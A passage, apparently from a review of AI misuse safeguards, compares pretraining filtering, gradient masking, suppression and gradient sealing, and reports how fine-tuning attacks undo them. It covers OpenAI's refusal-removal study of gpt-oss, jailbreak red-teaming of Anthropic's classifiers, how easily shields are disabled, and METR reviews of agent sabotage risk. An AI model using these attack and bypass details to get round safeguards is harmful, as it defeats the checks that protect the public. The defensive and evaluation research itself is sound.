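A model that has no knowledge of a subject might be unable to recognise it, and so unable to refuse to discuss it. Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with toxicity, which was harder to suppress in models trained on no toxic text. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

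The model with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model. It refused new health questions about twice as often, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Only the model trained on filtered documents did poorly, since it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

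Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with token removal only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because a model trained on polite text has seen most of the same words in other contexts. If this is right, a filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject but not to make fine distinctions within it. Small filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss vaccines but not how viruses spread might need another safeguard.

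### Storing a subject in weights that are later deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model read the unwanted text but control where it stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, resembles the detachable branches that Sundara Rajan and colleagues built into an image generator. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

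- On text labelled as belonging to the subject, training changes only the reserved weights.
- On text labelled as free of the subject, the model works with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to do without them.
- On text without a clear label, all the weights train normally.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works well when some of the text is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly those weights. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million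 tokens in the training data.

Their main test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The last two columns of the table express lost ability as wasted computation. For example, 7% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 7% less training.

| Method | Biology text that restored the normal loss | Cost in medicine, chemistry and environment | Cost in general knowledge |
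|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | – | – |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
| Filter for biology and the nearby subjects | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models had better general knowledge than unfiltered models because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. The effect of selective gradient masking lasted as long as that of the stricter filter, and masking did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects. But the simple biology filter's effect lasted almost as long and the filter cost much less, so masking makes most sense when the labels are poor.

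Masking could also give a developer two models from one training run, a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The main version was unsuitable for this because it was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted the reserved weights. A looser version learned biology much better and still lost most of it after the deletion.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, develop this idea with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run replaced five runs on filtered data. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, their method kept out more unwanted knowledge than filtering did. The researchers collaborated with Anthropic, but they say the company has not applied the method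 to its production models.

A technique similar to selective gradient masking can work on a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Further training puts the hazardous knowledge into designated experts, while the other experts train on general text with the designated ones switched off, so that any hazardous knowledge in those other experts decays. The developer can then remove the designated experts.

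### Training against the unwanted text

A filter normally throws away the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them to make the model worse at medicine while it learns everything else. They first remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the text, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step on the most medical quarter of what they removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

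θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the step size and c for the strength of the suppression. The first step lowers the loss and the second raises it. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation, and the method also needs a third to a half more memory.

The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Losses are given as changes from the loss of an unfiltered model before any fine-tuning. For questions, a higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

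| Method | Medical text that restored the normal loss | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

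Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. It also damaged knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did, except in the smallest models, where it raised the loss on biology questions more than any other method.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried the same kind of suppression on finished models with 521 million parameters. Compared with filtering alone, suppression after pretraining increased the amount of text needed by only 6%, while suppression during pretraining increased it 13.5-fold. The two versions used the same medical documents but protected general ability in different ways. This is some of the clearest evidence that timing matters, because most other comparisons of early and late safeguards use quite different methods.

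Starting the suppression earlier in pretraining was not always better. At the same model size, starting it 60% of the way through raised the factor from 13.5 to 16, but also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

Even the best result is a small obstacle in absolute terms. Undoing suppression took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. Every method in the comparison failed within the planned length of Glarou and Jaggi's attack.

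### Why filtering seems so much weaker here

The *Deep Ignorance* models still scored below the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, or about 50 passages from medical papers. Both studies removed documents before pretraining, so their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Parameters | Text removed | Measure of recovery | Text needed |
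|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | About 8% of documents | Score on biology questions | More than 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology filter | 254 million | 3.7% of tokens | Loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1 billion | 20% of tokens | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million |

The measures are very different. Fifty passages cannot replace the roughly 4 billion tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed, so the model probably learns from them how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so its loss on papers was only 0.21 lower than the filtered model's.

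Glarou and Jaggi's own data support this explanation. At the point where each model first matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, they also tested it on medical questions. They did this for all but their largest models. These are the results for 521 million parameters, again as changes from the unfiltered model:

| Method | Loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Loss when it matched the unfiltered model on papers |
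|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up at predicting medical papers but was no better at answering medical questions than before, so the 100,000 tokens had not supplied the missing medical knowledge. The model with RMU lost nearly all of its extra protection and ended up close to the model with filtering alone.

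Suppression also looks less impressive in the table. The suppressed model needed almost nine times as much text as the token-filtered one to match the unfiltered model on papers, but once both had matched it, they were equally bad at medical questions. After a longer attack of 16 million tokens on the billion-parameter models, the two again had equal scores on the questions, and both were still worse than the model with document filtering.

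But the choice between measuring loss and asking questions can't explain everything, because Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, and the attack on their filtered model needed 85 million tokens to reverse the filter's effect. That is more than half of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology that the filter had removed. Their unfiltered model had read Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used more articles of the same kind, so the filtered model had to make up for the training it had missed.

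Training settings probably also contributed. A single fine-tuning step in Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology text, more than twice as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed for their entire attack on the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that would undo each safeguard fastest.

The share of text removed doesn't explain the conflict, since filtering was easiest to undo in the study that removed the most. Model size doesn't explain it well either, because the amount of text needed to undo the filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million, as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models grew ninefold. But the *Deep Ignorance* models were even larger and had trained on about 27 times as much text, so scale may still have played a part.

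Neither headline figure measures how much work it would take to teach a filtered model a dangerous subject. The comparisons within each study are more informative because they use the same attack on every method. They show that filtering lasts longer than unlearning an unfiltered model. In the two studies that tested RMU this way, the difference ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending partly on the kind of filter. To compare filtering across studies, researchers would need to follow one model through a long attack and measure both its loss and its answers.

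### What changes as models grow

Most of these methods looked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from both kinds of filtering grew with model size. RMU, however, became easier to undo as models grew, and did so faster than filtering. Suppression tripled the text needed at 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 at 1 billion. With selective gradient masking, less knowledge leaked into the ordinary weights of larger models, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

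Roland and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones of the same size on virology, and recovered less of the gap after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. But they measured the gap in computation, and in absolute terms the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters more for misuse, and a large filtered model could contain enough knowledge to be dangerous even if it were far behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

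The trend also might not continue for very capable models, which Rathi and Radford warn could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter. They also found that mistakes in the labels quickly make a filter less effective. Stricter filtering can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes more useful text and makes the model slightly worse at everything.

### Unlearning that anticipates later training

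Ordinary unlearning makes a model less likely to give certain answers, but it doesn't slow the model's learning of new ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Their method changes a finished model so that it will learn a forbidden subject more slowly if someone later trains it on that subject.

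They first fine-tune a copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and record which neurons become more active. They then discard the copy and make those neurons hard to train in the original model. Many language models pass each neuron's input u through the function u / (1 + e^(−u)), called SiLU. Fine-tuning changes the weights feeding a neuron in proportion to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.01 when u is −6, so a neuron with an input of −6 learns about 40 times more slowly than one with an input of 0.

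To push the chosen neurons into this flat region, training adds a penalty of max(u − τ, 0)² on forbidden text, where τ is a negative threshold. Other parts of the objective discourage forbidden answers and preserve normal ability.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method on invented authors, about whom the models knew nothing. They used ten facts about each author for the defence and ten others for the attack. The table shows how much of the attacker's material the model could reproduce after five passes of fine-tuning, where lower is better. For each model, the middle column gives the best result from eight other defences.

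| Model | No defence | Best other defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 16.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.6% | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 90.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

The gains over the best rival were small, and sealing gave no protection on the largest model. The figure for that model fell to 45.1% when the defender had the attacker's exact data, but a real developer wouldn't know what data an attacker would use. On a smaller Qwen model, sealing reduced the average slope of the chosen neurons on the attacker's data by only about 23%.

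The results look much better on questions about hazardous biology, which the model in this test could already answer. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the model with gradient sealing scored 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But the model with RMU scored 34.8% under the same attack. Since other researchers have undone RMU with little effort, the attack was probably too weak to show whether sealing lasts any longer than RMU.

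## Safeguards in released models and what outsiders can check

Many of the experiments so far used small research models. Companies that release large models combine several safeguards, and their choice depends on whether they publish the weights. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and tested how dangerous the larger one could become without its refusals. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and can therefore add safeguards outside the models themselves. Outsiders can test how both companies' models behave, but they depend on the companies for most of the evidence about how the safeguards work.

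### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI filtered harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

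OpenAI added the other safeguards in post-training. It taught the models to reason about its safety policies before answering and to refuse requests that break them. It also taught them to rank instructions, so that rules set by a company building a product on gpt-oss take priority over a user's requests. The larger model followed this ranking less reliably than OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini. When users in one test tried to make the models say a phrase their instructions had forbidden, the larger model withheld it 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

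OpenAI deliberately did not train the gpt-oss models to keep bad thoughts out of their written reasoning, because a model trained this way can learn to hide its thinking and still misbehave. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can therefore read its reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour.

Halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data was not reduced, after removing both models' refusals. The two models did about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss did no worse than expected on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed most of the documents on a narrow subject. A model trained on half of the documents in a field may still be exposed to most of the field's facts. The comparison also provides little evidence about OpenAI's separate filter for dangerous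 material.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Fine-tuning can remove refusals from any open-weight model, so Wallace and colleagues studied what abilities the resulting model would give an attacker. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for harmful ability in biology and another for harmful ability in cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities.

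OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 below that level, so the researchers used o3 as a baseline for comparison.

The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it beat the experts' baseline of about 20% on long written questions about biological threats. The released version had scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, so testing that version alone would not have shown how well the model could answer.

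The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The retrained model scored three points lower than o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and neither model completed any task in simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, so more training on security alone was unlikely to fix them.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on biology. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but at least one rival came close on most tests. It led most clearly on a new set of questions about laboratory work. The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the rivals had no comparable training and most of their results came without web browsing.

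OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. A later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

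The study could not establish a true upper limit. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data, used simple tools and did not try further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that the filter had removed. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because successive releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

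The result also becomes less reliable over time. The published weights stay the same, but an attacker in late 2026 has better tools and AI assistance than OpenAI's researchers had in mid-2025.

### What the outside reviewers could change

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. They received an early draft, some unpublished details about the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers.

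The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test based on procedures that weren't available online.

OpenAI did not adopt three urgent recommendations from reviewers. They wanted it to use a stronger testing setup in all the evaluations, but OpenAI expected little further gain. They suggested dropping one imperfect laboratory test from the risk thresholds, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests didn't. They also proposed measuring how much an open model could add by answering questions that hosted models refuse. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because its hosted models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions.

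The reviewers therefore improved the study, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. It published the study on 5 August 2025, the same day as the model card. Other researchers could criticise the study only after the weights were public. They can repeat the tests on the released model, but OpenAI did not publish the retrained versions.

### A shield around Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do for a chatbot roughly what a shield does for a game-playing agent, but their rules are written in ordinary language and trained classifiers apply them.

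In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution" that lists permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known types of attack, then trained two classifiers on the resulting data.

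One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates

p = P(the whole answer will be harmful | the text so far)

and stops the answer if p rises above a threshold. During training, every partial answer carries the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer before it is finished.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests.

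An improved, more practical version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It refused an additional 0.38% of requests in ordinary use and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that participants in a later public challenge found one universal jailbreak.

The attack tests also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Safeguards also depend on the software that carries out the classifiers' decisions, so testers need to attack the whole system.

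### A cheaper shield

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the older system could miss harm when it judged requests and answers separately, because some answers look harmless without the question. They replaced the request classifier with one that reads both sides of the conversation, which made the safeguard stronger but increased the computation it needed by half.

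They then reduced the cost by screening conversations in two stages. In the final system, a probe first reads the activity inside Claude while it writes. The probe is a simple formula,

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model has to calculate a anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, for a pair of open-weight models, that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion.

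If the probe flags a conversation, the system sends it to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic went to the larger classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The table compares four versions. A weakness counts as serious if an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

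| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The new shield uses much less computation than the old one. The table's computation figures are relative to the old shield, and Anthropic estimates that the new shield uses about 1% as much computation as running the model.

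The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first study, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the version with two classifiers. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower still. Scientists may be wrongly refused more often than the average user, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

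The evidence on attacks is promising but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have been expected to find 3.7. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The versions are also harder to compare because they protected different Claude models and the researchers changed some of the test questions and rewards.

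Paid testers can miss weaknesses too. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final system when the paper came out in January 2026.

### Why the shield stays behind

A classifier is a separate program, so it isn't part of a model's weights. Developers can release one alongside the model, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done with their companion safety models, but users don't have to switch it on. Casper and colleagues say such tools are valuable for honest users but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

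Although the probe reads the model's internal activity, it is just as easy to leave out, because the model writes the same answer whether or not anyone calculates the probe's score. A probe released with the model's weights might also become less accurate after fine-tuning, because it was fitted to the internal activity of the original model.

For the same reason, a good test result for a shielded model is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody stole its weights. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not count on a shield for gpt-oss, so it based its case for release on how little harm the model could do without one.

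An advantage of hosted safeguards is that the company can update them for every user at once. If someone discovers a new attack, the company can retrain the classifiers or change the constitution.

### What each safeguard leaves to inspect

The table shows who usually holds the evidence for each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The filter, its error rates and the removed documents | The developer |
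| Constraint in the training objective | The reward, the limit and the training records | The developer |
| Fine-tuning, repair or editing | The weights before and after | Anyone, if both versions are public; otherwise the developer |
| Shield | The rules, the classifier, the threshold and a log of blocked requests | The company that runs it, though it may publish the rules |
| Any of these | Tests of the released system | Anyone with access to it |
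| Any safeguard in the weights | Tests after further fine-tuning | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise people the developer invites |

OpenAI says in its documentation that it filtered the data for gpt-oss, but it doesn't give the number of documents removed or the filter's error rate there. Outsiders can't work these out from the weights. *Deep Ignorance* is much easier to check because its released models include versions trained on filtered and unfiltered data, from both before and after the final stage of pretraining, so outsiders can measure what the filter changed at each stage.

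Even with a complete filter log, an auditor would still have to test the model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that it left certain data out without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues describe such "proof of training" methods as far too expensive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. The methods also work best for simple facts, such as whether a given document was in the data, and proving that a developer applied a filter would not show that the filter was good.

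Comparing weights can show what safety training changed only if the developer publishes versions from before and after it. OpenAI released gpt-oss after post-training, so outsiders have no earlier version to compare. The public weights are more useful for tracing what other people do with a model. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor, and can reconstruct family trees from weights alone. But mapping a large platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. People have already shared thousands of text models that they fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

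A shield's rules are easier to read than a model's weights. Sharma and colleagues published the constitutions from their study, so anyone can dispute what the rules allow and forbid. They reasonably left out some technical details that attackers could use, so an outsider can't confirm from the paper how the shield on a current Claude model works.

### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. They counted what developers reported, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a model lacked the safeguard.

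| Subject | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of deliberate modification | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist modification | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracking copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Even the six are less informative than they look. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 each have one to three sentences on the subject, and some of the longer descriptions are about safety fine-tuning rather than pretraining data. Casper and colleagues also examined image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes, and found any mention of choosing data for safety in only two, FLUX and Wan.

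The most serious gap is the lack of tests for deliberate modification, because such tests measure the model as an attacker could alter it. There is also no agreed way to run them, so a developer can pick a test that its safeguard will pass. *TamperBench* covers nine kinds of modification, but researchers have studied fine-tuning much more than other changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

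Developers also can't tell how much protection filtering the training data gives a model that can search the web. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject is worse at finding and using that knowledge online than a model that already has it. Filtering might still help, because human experts search their own fields better than novices do.

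Anyone can download an open-weight model, but researchers may face legal risks in testing it. Some major developers don't consistently promise not to act against good-faith safety researchers, and some hinder their work with legal terms or technical obstacles. Casper and colleagues also note that companies have little commercial reason to develop strong safeguards for the models they give away.

### What invited reviewers can see

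Outsiders can't fine-tune a hosted model freely or examine its internal activity. Some companies therefore give selected reviewers more access than the public.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest example, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might pursue goals of their own. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This is much more access than a public chatbot provides, and it covers models that the public may never use.

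Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. Anthropic revised the report in March 2026, and METR reviewed both versions. METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated research and later updated that review. Readers of the public reports had to rely partly on METR's judgement of the material they couldn't see.

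Reviewers' access can vary from one review to the next. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. A reviewer with only a report can judge whether the company's argument is coherent, but can't check the experiments behind it.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions. METR clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology in response to the company's feedback, without changing any conclusions. If a company blocked a review under such terms, the public might never know that the review existed. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews.
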